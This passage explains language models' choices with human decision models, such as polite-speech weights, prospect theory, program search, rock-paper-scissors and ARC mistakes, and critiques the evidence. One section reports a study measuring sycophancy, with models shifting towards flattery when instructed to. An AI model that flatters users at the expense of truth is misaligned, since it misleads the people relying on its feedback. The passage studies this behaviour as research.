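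*Investigating Cognitive Salience and SHAPley Values for Model Explainability* (Thomson, Cranford and Lebiere, 2025) again uses the memory model as a surrogate, forcing it to follow another classifier's decisions. The paper compares the result with SHAP, a widely used method from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. It reports that cognitive salience scales better than the version of SHAP designed for trees, and discusses cases where the two disagree. These disagreements are hard to settle without a classifier whose true rule is known, such as the package-loading program.

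They also present the effect of recency, frequency and order on the salience as an advantage. This may be appropriate for a human analyst, whose judgement can depend on what happened recently. But a trained classifier with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same input whatever came before, so if shuffling the examples changes its explanation, the change comes from ACT-R.

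## Fitting equations of human choice to language models

Psychologists and economists often use an equation to summarise how a person chooses. The equation has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as one for how much more the person minds losing £10 than enjoys winning it. Researchers now fit the same equations to language models' choices. Unlike the ACT-R surrogates, these equations store no past cases, so the explanation has to come from the fitted parameters.

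The researcher gives a language model a written experiment designed for people, asks each question many times and counts the answers. A program then finds the parameter values that make an equation of human choice best fit the counts. The researcher interprets these values as tendencies of the language model, such as caution or eagerness to please.

Most of these equations end with the formula that ACT-R uses for recall. The probability of choosing option a depends on its utility U(a), a number for how attractive it is, and β takes the place of 1/τ:

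P(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / Σ_b e^(β·U(b))

With β close to 0 the choice is nearly random, and with a large β the option with the highest utility almost always wins.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that language models pick their next word by this same formula, using a score that the network computes for each word. If a model has to answer "A" or "B", a researcher with access to the network can read the two scores and treat the difference as a difference in utility. But any set of scores could be called utilities, so experiments have to show whether these scores behave like those of a consistent chooser.

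### The polite-speech model

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models 13 scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion of their work, such as a cake, poem or presentation. For example, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted, and the expert thinks it deserves one star out of five. The researchers asked the models what the person giving the opinion would say. The eight possible replies were four descriptions and their negations, such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

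Their equation comes from a 2020 study of polite speech in people. It gives each reply the utility

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

where the three weights add up to 1.

- U_inf is for being informative. It is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true rating from the reply.
- U_soc is for being kind. It is the average rating that the listener would infer, so a more flattering reply scores higher.
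- U_pre is for appearing a certain way. It is the logarithm of the probability that the listener credits the speaker with a particular mix of motives, φ (phi), which runs from 0 (only wants to be kind) to 1 (only wants to inform).

All three terms depend on what a listener would take each reply to mean, so the researchers also asked each language model yes/no questions about whether a speaker with a given opinion of the cake thought it was, say, "not good".

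An invented example with a one-star cake shows how choices reveal the weights. Suppose that "terrible" leaves the listener 80% sure of one star and 20% sure of two, while "not amazing" makes one, two, three and four stars equally likely. Leaving out the third term, the utilities are:

| Reply | U_inf | U_soc | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
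| "Terrible" | −0.22 | 1.2 | **0.20** | 0.63 |
| "Not amazing" | −1.39 | 2.5 | −0.22 | **0.95** |

A speaker who mostly wants to inform says "terrible", and one who mostly wants to be kind says "not amazing". The choice changes when the weight on informing is about 0.53, so one choice shows only whether the speaker's weight is above or below that value. Choices about cakes of every rating narrow the range further.

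Murthy and colleagues estimated the parameters by Bayesian inference. They treated all parameter values as equally probable at first, then used Bayes' rule to give more weight to values that made the observed answers likely. The program Stan drew thousands of samples from the resulting distribution. They used the average of the samples as the estimate and the spread as a measure of its uncertainty.

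### Reasoning effort, instructions and training

The first set of tests used commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, low effort or medium effort, where effort is how much reasoning a model may write before it answers. On average, φ was 0.23 higher with low effort and 0.21 higher with medium effort than with no reasoning. The replies given with reasoning thus fit a speaker who wants to seem informative. The weight on being informative also rose for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, while none of the three weights changed significantly for Google's.

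Reasoning may not have caused this change. In each family, the version without reasoning was a different model from the versions with it. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ChatGPT-4o with o4-mini. Low and medium reasoning effort used the same model, and φ did not differ significantly between them, so other differences between the models could explain the change.

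Instructions had clearer effects. The weight on informing and φ both rose when the prompt asked for accurate feedback rather than kindness, and both fell when it asked for kindness rather than accuracy, with φ falling sharply. Human participants given the same goals shifted in the same direction but by less, with φ at 0.49 for those told to be informative and 0.37 for those told to be kind. This is some evidence that the parameters measure what their names suggest, since a weight on informing should rise when the prompt asks for information.

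The researchers also ran eight training runs of their own, covering every combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two collections of feedback and two training algorithms, and fitted the equation repeatedly during training. As they had predicted, both starting models put more weight on informing when trained on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, than when trained on HH-RLHF, which puts more emphasis on harmlessness. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The starting model mattered more than the feedback or the algorithm, and Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did with either collection.

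Murthy and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. They expected a sycophantic speaker, who cares more about seeming kind than about the listener's feelings or the facts, to have a low φ, a high weight on appearances, and low weights on informing and being kind. All three model families moved to this pattern when told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, and the sharpest change was between no reasoning and low reasoning effort.

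However, the models had been told to flatter. Developers worry about sycophancy that appears without such an instruction, and without one these models leaned towards being informative. So the experiment shows what obeying an instruction to flatter looks like in this equation. Fitting the equation to models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, as the researchers suggest, would be a better test.

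### A weak test of fit

The researchers checked the fit by predicting answers they had held back. The mean squared error was 0.03 with the fitted parameters and 0.06 with random ones. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the comparison is weak. The random values came from broad distributions, and many described speakers quite unlike any of the language models, so almost any sensible fit would beat them.

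An error of 0.03 may not be small. If it is a squared error averaged over the eight replies, a typical prediction is off by about 0.17, which is more than the average probability of a reply (0.125). A surrogate that gave every reply a probability of 1/8 would have an error of 0.11 for a language model that always gives the same reply, but only 0.026 for one that divides its answers evenly among three. Whether 0.03 is a good result therefore depends on how varied the language model's answers were.

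A better baseline for the equation would be a table of how often the language model gave each reply to each star rating in the fitting data. If the equation predicted nearly as well as the table with only five parameters, that would support the claim about behaviour. Another useful baseline would be the same equation without the term for appearances. If this shorter equation predicted as well as the full one, there would be little evidence for the sycophancy pattern. The researchers accept that the goals in their equation may not be the ones that best describe language models. They mention new human-machine vocabulary as a possible remedy, which raises the dispute over human words again.

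### Prospect theory, with one gamble worked through

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. It replaces amounts of money with subjective values, and probabilities with decision weights:

v(x) = x^σ for a gain, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^σ for a loss

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If σ is below 1, each additional pound counts for less than the one before. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

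Take a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, use σ = 0.670, λ = 2.630 and γ = 0.685 as their human benchmark. Counting money in thousands:

1. The subjective values are 5^0.67 = 2.94 and 3.5^0.67 = 2.31.
2. The decision weight of an 80% chance is w(0.8) = 0.666.
3. The gamble is worth 0.666 × 2.94 = 1.96 and the certain amount 2.31, a difference of about 0.36 in favour of certainty.
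4. The choice formula gives a 59% chance of taking the certain amount if β = 1, and 97% if β = 10.

The gamble pays 4,000 on average, so this person gives up 500 for certainty. If both amounts are losses instead, each value is multiplied by −2.63. The gamble is then worth −5.15 and the certain loss −6.09, so the person gambles.

The second case also shows why the parameters can be hard to estimate. The difference between the two losses is 2.63 × 0.36, and the choice formula multiplies this by β. A person with λ = 2.63 and β = 1 therefore makes the same choices between losses as one with λ = 1 and β = 2.63. An experiment that offers only choices between losses cannot distinguish a strong dislike of losing from a tendency to choose consistently.

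### Reasoning and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the gamble above and two others to 20 language models and 360 people, both as gains and as losses. The models fell into two groups, neither of which chose much like people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff and ignored the order of the options. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 chose the higher average payoff less reliably and responded strongly to order. Comparisons of open models suggest that the difference comes from training in mathematical reasoning.

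This finding rests on the choices themselves and needs no equation. The researchers then fitted prospect theory in two versions. The standard one has the parameters σ, λ, γ and β. To avoid the problem with losses, their preferred version drops λ and has separate values of β for gains and losses. The two versions fit about equally well, but for gambles with stated probabilities they give very different estimates:

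| | σ, preferred version | σ, standard version | γ, preferred version | γ, standard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 1.30 |

In the preferred version, people and GPT-5.1 have the same attitude to risk, whereas in the standard version people are extremely cautious and GPT-5.1 seeks risk.

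The cause is underdetermination, which is easy to verify for GPT-5.1. Both of its pairs of values (0.87 with 0.81, and 1.33 with 1.16) lead to the same choice in each of the three gambles, as does σ = γ = 1, which describes a player who compares average payoffs. When β is large, all three pairs predict practically identical behaviour. The paper's 95% interval for GPT-5.1's σ in the preferred version is 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate of 0.87. The interval for people is 0.32 to 3.59.

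Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters are hard to identify, and describe them as a "descriptive summary" rather than a mechanism. The reasoning models' behaviour can be summarised more simply as choosing the option with the higher average payoff, a rule with no parameters to estimate. Testing whether the fitting procedure could recover the known parameters of simulated players would have shown in advance how little three gambles constrain four parameters.

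### Gambling and learning tasks

Tasks with many rounds provide more data. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three standard tests, with 120 people per test. Most of the models did better than people, and the fitted parameters differed from the human ones. These parameters are poor evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the models' decision processes are fundamentally different from ours, though the conclusion may be true.

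In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws from four decks of cards for 80 rounds and has to discover which ones pay off in the long run. The equation gives deck j an expected value E_j, which changes after every round:

new E_j = A · old E_j + (utility of the result, if the player drew from deck j)

The parameter A is the share of the old value that is kept after each round. With A = 0.9, a result from ten rounds ago has 35% of its original influence, and with A = 0.5 it has 0.1%. All five language models had a higher A than people did, which Li and colleagues interpret as relying more on past results.

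But in every round, the prompt listed all the model's earlier choices and their results, while people saw the result of each round and a running total and had to remember the rest. A person with a written record might also have a high A. The parameter describes the behaviour correctly, but part of the difference between the model and people probably comes from how the experiment presented the results.

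The Cambridge Gambling Task raises a different problem. Ten boxes, some red and some blue, hide one coin. The player guesses its colour and bets part of the score. If r is the share of red boxes and the player has no favourite colour, the equation gives the probability of guessing red as

r^α / (r^α + (1 − r)^α)

The researchers call α "probability distortion". All five language models had higher values than people, and the researchers conclude that the models tend to see likely events as even likelier than they are. Yet the best strategy is to guess the more common colour every time. With six red boxes and four blue ones, a player with α = 1 guesses red 60% of the time, and a player needs an α of about 11 to guess red 99% of the time. So a player who knows the exact odds and acts on them sensibly gets a high α, just like one with a distorted view of probability. The language models guessed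 the more common colour almost every time, which is enough to raise α.

The bets are more informative. People bet more when the odds were better, while the language models changed their bets much less, and two of them bet around 90% of their score whatever the odds. This difference in behaviour is visible without fitting any equation. In the third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Four of the five models reacted more strongly than people to praise and correction, while DeepSeek-R1 was less sensitive to praise.

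### Similar choices without the same mechanism

A theory that describes intermediate steps makes predictions about more than the final choice. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, used one to test 12 language models in about 140,000 trials. The theory, by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, concerns purchases such as a choice between ordinary and fancy jam. It has three steps:

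1. The setting leads the buyer to see the purchase as a treat or as a practical matter. A farm shop suggests a treat, and a convenience store suggests a staple.
2. A buyer who sees a treat pays more attention to quality and less to price.
3. The buyer chooses the jam with the higher value of (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price).

The researchers wrote pairs of options for 100 products and added cues such as "this feels like a reasonable treat" or "just a practical choice". All 12 models chose the expensive option more often after a treat cue than after a practical one, on average more than twice as often. From these choices alone, someone might conclude that language models shop as people do.

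Such a shift has other possible causes. Suppose the fancy jam is 3 points better and costs 4 points more, and both weights are 1. Its advantage is 3 − 4 = −1, so the buyer takes the ordinary jam. A treat cue could raise the weight on quality to 1.5, which makes the advantage 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. Or it could leave the weights alone and add a bonus of 1.5 to anything expensive, which also gives 0.5. To tell these explanations apart, one has to change the jam's quality and price. If the fancy jam is 6 points better and costs 8 more, its advantage is +1 under the first explanation and −0.5 under the second.

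Sun and colleagues varied prices and descriptions in this way and measured how strongly the choices responded. They could do this for ten of the models. The theory predicts that a treat cue makes a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both sensitivities changed as predicted in 26% of the combinations of model and cue, and about 25% would do so if cues pushed each sensitivity up or down at random. In another 62%, both sensitivities rose or both fell, so only one of the changes was as predicted. Perhaps those cues made the models more or less decisive in general, as a change in β would. The mechanism claim therefore fails for most cues, although the choices moved in the same direction as people's.

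The evidence about the first step is more favourable. When the prompt began with eight example purchases, changing them all from practical to treat-like raised the share of expensive choices from 49% to 74%, even though the final question had no cue. Cues had the most effect on products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly treats, like watercolour paints. We would expect both results if the models sort purchases into these two categories. But treat-like examples might make any expensive answer more likely, and a cue can do little to change a choice that is already nearly certain. The researchers also warn that other theories could predict the same behaviour.

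Their conclusion that language models and people choose by different mechanisms also depends on the theory being right about people. They took the predictions about people from earlier studies and did not give human participants the same questions.

### When wording and order change the parameters

Critics object that a language model's fitted loss aversion changes too much when a question is rephrased to count as a trait. Wang and colleagues asked seven models to choose between 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each. By their criteria, prospect theory did not fit two of the models at all. Estimates of λ, the loss-aversion parameter, ranged from 0.01, the opposite of loss aversion, to 4.

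They then measured what probability each model attached to words such as "likely", and replaced the probabilities with those words. For most models σ changed little, but λ and γ shifted considerably. The parameters shifted less in larger models, but still weren't stable. The researchers don't claim that people would do better, because they had no matching human experiment.

The order of the options matters too. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models a choice between two identical investments, and most of the models strongly favoured one position. Adding a third investment that was worse than one of the first two often changed how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. The models' ranking of investments was much more stable. All the models preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C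 and C to A.

The problem appears in other studies too. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), changing the prompt could make a preference appear or disappear, and models seemed to favour the first option more strongly when the prompt was phrased as a command. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which asked how much money would make up for an inconvenience, found the largest changes when the prompt was switched from English to another language.

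One reply from researchers who fit these equations is to cancel the effect of position. Buchanan and Foster present every pair in both orders, measure the first option's lead over the second in each, and take half the difference. If a model's preference for A is worth 1 and being listed first is worth 2, then A leads by 3 when it is first, and B leads by 1 when B is first. Half of 3 − 1 is 1, the preference without the effect of position. This works if position adds the same amount every time.

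Murthy and colleagues shuffle the replies and average over three ways of framing the scenario, so that a preference for a position is not mistaken for a preference for kindness. But averaging over order can also mislead. A model that always picks the first option will pick each gamble half the time across both orders. An equation with no term for order can only reproduce this with a β close to 0, which wrongly describes the model as indecisive. This probably explains part of the low β that Ge and colleagues found for conversational models, which were fairly decisive on any single prompt but easily swayed by order.

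Another reply is that the main patterns hold when the prompts are reworded. Ge and colleagues tried three opening phrases on eight models and found the same two groups. Li and colleagues tried up to 19 variations, including medical scenarios and role-play, and saw no qualitative change, though they ran this check only on GPT-4o. These checks support the broad comparisons but do not show that a particular value of λ or α would stay the same.

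There is also evidence that a fitted parameter can be accurate when the model follows the equation. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices then matched the target closely. This resembles a recovery test, but it provides little evidence about models not trained to follow the equation. If no existing equation fits, a researcher can use a program to search for a new one, as the next section describes.

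A model's choices may depend more on its task than on small changes of wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B which of two countries it preferred, in settings such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Changing the setting shifted the answers far more than paraphrasing the request did. An auditor who wants to know how an investment assistant handles risk should therefore fit the equation to the answers it gives under its real instructions, because parameters estimated from bare laboratory gambles may not apply to that task.

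## Searching for programs that reproduce behaviour

For the surrogates described so far, researchers chose a form in advance, such as a tree, a state machine or an equation, and a fitting program filled in the details. A language model can also propose the form, by writing short programs that describe how an agent might choose. Many of its proposals are poor, but this matters little if a computer can test each one against recorded behaviour and keep the best.

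This approach began with data from people and animals. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. They applied it to the behaviour of three species learning by trial and error which options gave rewards. For each species, it found programs that outperformed the best existing cognitive models.

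### How the search works

A search for a program that imitates the delivery robot might start from one that gives "go" and "stop" equal probability.

1. Show a language model the current program, some earlier ones and their scores, and ask for a change that would raise the score. It might add a line that makes "stop" more likely when a pedestrian is near.
2. Leave the numbers in the program open, such as how much more likely, and let a standard optimiser find the values that give the robot's recorded choices the highest probability. This probability is the program's likelihood.
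3. Score the fitted program on records that the optimiser did not use.
4. Add it to a pool in which high-scoring programs are more likely to become the starting point for the next change, and go back to step 1.

The outer loop searches over program structures, and the inner loop searches for their numerical values. The search can find only programs that the language model proposes, although the language model doesn't select which ones to keep. The engineer still chooses the inputs, so the programs can't use a concept that the inputs leave out, such as wet pavement.

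Programs aren't necessarily easy to understand. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that predict the choices of people, monkeys, rats and flies in five experiments. When the search rewarded only fit, the best programs predicted about as well as recurrent neural networks but were nearly 13 times as complex as models designed by experts. A second search simplified the programs while keeping their fit above a set floor. When the floor was halfway between the expert model's score and the best score, the programs were simpler than the experts' models and easy to understand. When it was 90% of the way to the best score, the researchers often couldn't fully understand the programs.

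Some of the simpler programs led to discoveries. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly among four options. The program fitted to their choices replaced the value of the chosen option with its latest reward, and moved the values of the other options towards the average of recent rewards. This implies that a high reward on the last round should make people repeat their choice, while high rewards on earlier rounds should make them switch, because those earlier rewards now raise only the values of the other options. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it. They still regard the programs as hypotheses that may not match how the brain works.

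### Language models at rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026) used this kind of search to compare how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. A player can win this game consistently only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, making 129,087 choices. Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the bot's own last move. The other eight predicted the player's next move from patterns in their play and chose the move that would beat it. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play 20 games against every bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model.

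The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people. They reached a nearly optimal win rate against the fixed-rule bots sooner than people did, though people eventually reached a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long history.

For each language model, and for people as a group, the researchers then searched for a program that predicts the next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the candidate programs. After each round of a game, a program receives both players' moves and points, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each possible next move. It can have up to ten adjustable numbers. The researchers used half of the games for the search and kept the other half for evaluation.

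The search rewarded simplicity as well as likelihood. Its measure of complexity was Halstead effort, which estimates how hard a program is to understand by counting its operators (such as = and +) and operands (variables and constants). If a program has n₁ different operators and n₂ different operands, which appear N₁ and N₂ times in total, then

effort = (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(n₁ + n₂) × (n₁/2) · (N₂/n₂)

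The line "value = value + rate × error" has three operators, each used once, and three operands, used four times in total. Its effort is 7 × 2.58 × 1.5 × 1.33, or about 36. The measure ignores names, so changing "rate" to "x7" would make the line harder to read without affecting its score.

The search produces many programs, some simpler and some more accurate. Wang and colleagues first discarded any program if another was better on one of these measures and no worse on the other. They then chose the simplest remaining program whose score on the evaluation games was within 0.005 of the best. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the program gave to the moves played, so guessing at random scores 0.333. If three programs scored 0.491, 0.488 and 0.480, the rule would drop the third and choose the simpler of the other two. The tolerance of 0.005 works like λ in the first section,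 since a larger value would give a shorter explanation of the same player.

### How well the programs predict

For all five kinds of player, the best program predicted moves much better than an established equation for learning in games, which the researchers extended to include the last two rounds. It predicted people and GPT OSS 120B as well as a recurrent network did, and the other three players better. Matching or beating the networks doesn't show that the programs captured everything predictable, because the networks were small, with 8 or 16 units per layer, and the researchers think they overfitted.

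Wang and colleagues also replayed the recorded games, drew each move from the program's probabilities, and got win rates close to the real ones. Before every move, the program received the true history rather than one built from its own choices, so this was not a closed-loop test.

The grid-game study with ACT-R left open whether a surrogate predicts its own player better than it predicts others. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping the structure of each program and refitting its numbers to every other player. The program for people predicted the language models less well than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable, with a loss of at most 0.017. That loss is more than three times the tolerance used to choose the programs, so GPT 5.1 may play somewhat differently. The test is good evidence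 for the behaviour claim that people and the stronger language models play differently and that the programs capture part of the difference.

### Do larger opponent models explain the wins?

Every program has a table of values, which records how successful each move has been, and an opponent model, which tracks the opponent's habits. The sizes listed here are the number of entries each program stores.

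| Player | Table of values | Opponent model | Learns from moves it did not play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 (how often each move occurs) | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 (how often each move occurs) | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 27 | 9 (which move follows which) | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 27 (which move follows each pair of moves) | Yes |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more because they maintain more complex models of their opponents. Players with larger opponent models did win more, but the programs also differ in other ways, and the details of the game raise doubts about this explanation.

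The stronger models' advantage was especially clear against two bots that react to the result of the last round. One repeats its move after a win, switches to the move that beats its last one after a loss, and switches to the move that its last one beats after a tie. Predicting this bot requires both players' last moves, but the opponent model in the Gemini programs uses only the bot's own. A pattern such as "paper follows rock" holds only while the bot keeps losing. The table of values can store the whole rule because it uses both players' moves. The program for people has a table of the same size, although it looks up entries using a running average of the opponent's moves instead of only the last one. The larger opponent model therefore probably doesn't fully explain Gemini's success against these bots.

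Another possible explanation for why the stronger models learned faster than people is that the programs for the language models also update the values of moves the player did not make, for example by working out what those moves would have earned (see the last column of the table). In the Gemini 2.5 Pro program, each round updates three entries instead of one. One could test this explanation by adding the larger opponent model and the extra updates to the human program separately, and seeing which improves its predictions of Gemini's moves more.

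The experiment also gave the language models an advantage, because every prompt contained the complete history of the game, while people had to remember earlier rounds. The Iowa Gambling Task comparison had the same problem. The program for people also has a single set of numbers fitted to hundreds of players. If some players tracked sequences of moves and others did not, a simple opponent model might fit the group best without describing the more skilful players. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that experts would probably model their opponents in more sophisticated ways.

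They also do not claim to have found the true mechanism, and call the programs "mechanistic hypotheses validated by predictive fit to data". One reason for this caution is that a program carries its tables from one round to the next, whereas each move by a language model was a separate query, so the model had to work everything out again from the written history. It might compute something like an opponent model each time, and the researchers suggest using probes to look for one.

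Another concern is that the language model may have based its proposals on existing theories of human behaviour. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on hypotheses designed for humans, but in the prompt they print for AlphaEvolve, they ask for models of human behaviour and tell the language model that it is an expert in behavioural game theory. Learning from rewards and modelling opponents are standard ideas in that field. Most of the well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro included both ideas, which the researchers took as a sign of their importance, but this could also reflect what the language model tends to propose.

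### Finding the rule behind a wrong answer

A program can also explain a single answer. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used programs to explain individual mistakes on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

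LeGris and colleagues study the mistakes people make on puzzles because a correct answer gives little evidence of how someone reached it. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

Their method starts from a program that solves the puzzle, written in a language with 160 basic functions for handling grids.

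1. Give a language model the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer. Ask it to change a few lines so that the program produces the wrong answer. The researchers collected five proposals with a limit of two lines, five with a limit of four and five with a limit of eight.
2. Make the changes and delete any lines that no longer affect the output.
3. Run the new program on the test grid, and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer. For outputs of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ.

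For the puzzle above, replacing "least common" with "rightmost" is enough. The researchers applied the method to 6,261 different wrong answers from 1,387 people, after removing near misses and answers that copied one of the grids. They also collected mistakes from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Solver | Puzzle accuracy | Mistakes reproduced | Share of those due to a wrong attribute |
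|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 63.7% |

The first two columns of figures and the last figure for people cover the 400 puzzles that the language models also attempted. The language models' figures in the last column cover only the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models made at least one mistake, so they are not directly comparable with the figure for people. With a second set of puzzles included, the method reproduced 49.1% of people's mistakes. The language model's suggestions were important to this result. An exhaustive search of more than 16 million single-line changes reproduced only 25.8% of people's mistakes on the first set, and searching every combination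 of several changes would be impractical.

A language model sorted the resulting programs into seven kinds of error and an unclassified group. The most common error was using the wrong attribute, such as "rightmost" instead of "least common". Among people's reproduced mistakes, 11.9% left out part of the rule, 10.8% applied a different transformation to the right objects, and 22.3% were unclassified. The other four kinds were rarer: applying the rule to only some of the objects, confusing similar operations (such as rotating the wrong way), doing the steps in the wrong order, and being off by one.

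### Less reasoning, simpler rules

LeGris and colleagues found that the programs that reproduced people's mistakes were shorter than the correct ones. The method favours this result because it can remove lines but not add them. As a control, they also used it to reproduce correct answers. On the first set of puzzles, the programs for mistakes were 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% for correct answers.

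For GPT-OSS-120B, the corresponding difference was 29.3 points at low effort, 23.3 at medium and 18.6 at high. At higher effort, more of its mistakes came from a wrong attribute and fewer were unclassifiable. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the polite-speech study, which used different models with and without reasoning, because it uses the same network throughout and covers only the shared puzzles. The researchers suggest that people and machines with limited resources settle for a rule that is good enough.

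However, the control can't correct for mistakes that the method misses. If a mistake comes from a rule more complicated than the correct one, its program may need extra lines, which the method does not allow. Such mistakes would be among the half that the method failed to reproduce. It also reproduced fewer mistakes from the more accurate models, perhaps because their mistakes were more elaborate. The finding about simplicity therefore applies only to the mistakes that the method reproduced.

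The examples in each puzzle provide another check, because anyone who inferred a rule from them would expect it to fit at least one. Only 22.6% of people's reproduced mistakes had programs that fitted any of the examples. Some of the other mistakes may come from people who understood the correct rule but carried it out badly, or who had a different rule that happens to give the same answer. In either case, the program is a better description of the grid they drew than of the rule they had in mind. On the 56 shared puzzles, about 47% of the programs for Qwen3.5-27B's mistakes fitted at least one example.

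The method's programs have also not been shown to predict anything new. In the rock-paper-scissors study, programs had to predict moves from games that were not used to fit them, whereas here the search was given each wrong answer before it produced the program. With a language model, one could test a program by giving the model another grid for the same puzzle and checking whether the model makes the mistake the program predicts. This would take several attempts, because the models' answers vary from run to run.

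People and language models made similar kinds of mistakes but often on different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with a language model's at 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between language models. Programs for the language models' mistakes added arithmetic in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people's mistakes, while those for people's mistakes more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step.

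### Planting errors to test the method

LeGris and colleagues ran a recovery test to find out whether the method identifies the right kind of error. They altered correct programs in known ways and checked the results by hand, which gave them 148 planted errors covering all the categories. They then gave the method only the wrong answers these programs produced.

When the method could change up to three lines, it found a program with the right output for 147 of the 148 errors. But it assigned the right category to only 76.4% of the 148, compared with 75.0% when it could change up to two lines and 64.9% when it could change only one.

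Part of the loss came from labelling, since the language model chose the right category only 85.1% of the time even when it was given the planted program. Most of the remaining loss arose because different programs can give the same output. The method recovered the exact planted program in 62% to 65% of cases. When it found a different program, the category was right only 57.3% of the time.

For example, a rule might turn single cells into 3 × 3 squares of a new colour, and the planted error might leave the centre cell in its original colour. One program reproduces this error by colouring only the background cells around the centre, which counts as applying the rule to too few cells. Another draws the ring and omits the step that fills in the middle, which counts as leaving out a step. More searching can't settle which is right, because both programs produce the same grid. A query can distinguish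 two programs if they differ on some other grid, but no evidence about behaviour can distinguish programs that agree on every grid. The section on whether categories exist inside the network discusses this problem, called underdetermination, in general.

The result for real mistakes is probably worse than 76.4%. The researchers made the planted errors by editing correct programs, which is how the method assumes mistakes arise. Of the 148 planted errors, 124 needed only one changed line, while the programs for people's mistakes needed 2.84 changes on average. The method also typically found two programs for each human mistake, and in a real case nobody knows which is right, if either is.

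### Keeping several programs at once

One response to this uncertainty is to keep several programs and weight them. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, do this with a system called ROTE. A language model watches an agent for a short time and writes many Python programs that might explain its actions. ROTE then weights each program by Bayes' rule:

weight of program ∝ prior × product over all steps of P(observed action | program)

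The prior favours short programs. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, which allows for occasional actions that the program does not predict.

Suppose the delivery robot has faced ten crossings. The program "stop if a pedestrian is near, otherwise go" predicts nine of its actions correctly and "always go" predicts seven. With two possible actions and ε = 0.1, each extra correct prediction multiplies a program's relative weight by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the first program's two extra correct predictions multiply its relative weight by 81. If "always go" has four times the prior weight because it is shorter, the first program still has about 95% of the total weight after the ten crossings. At the next crossing with a pedestrian, the two programs together give an 86% chance of stopping.

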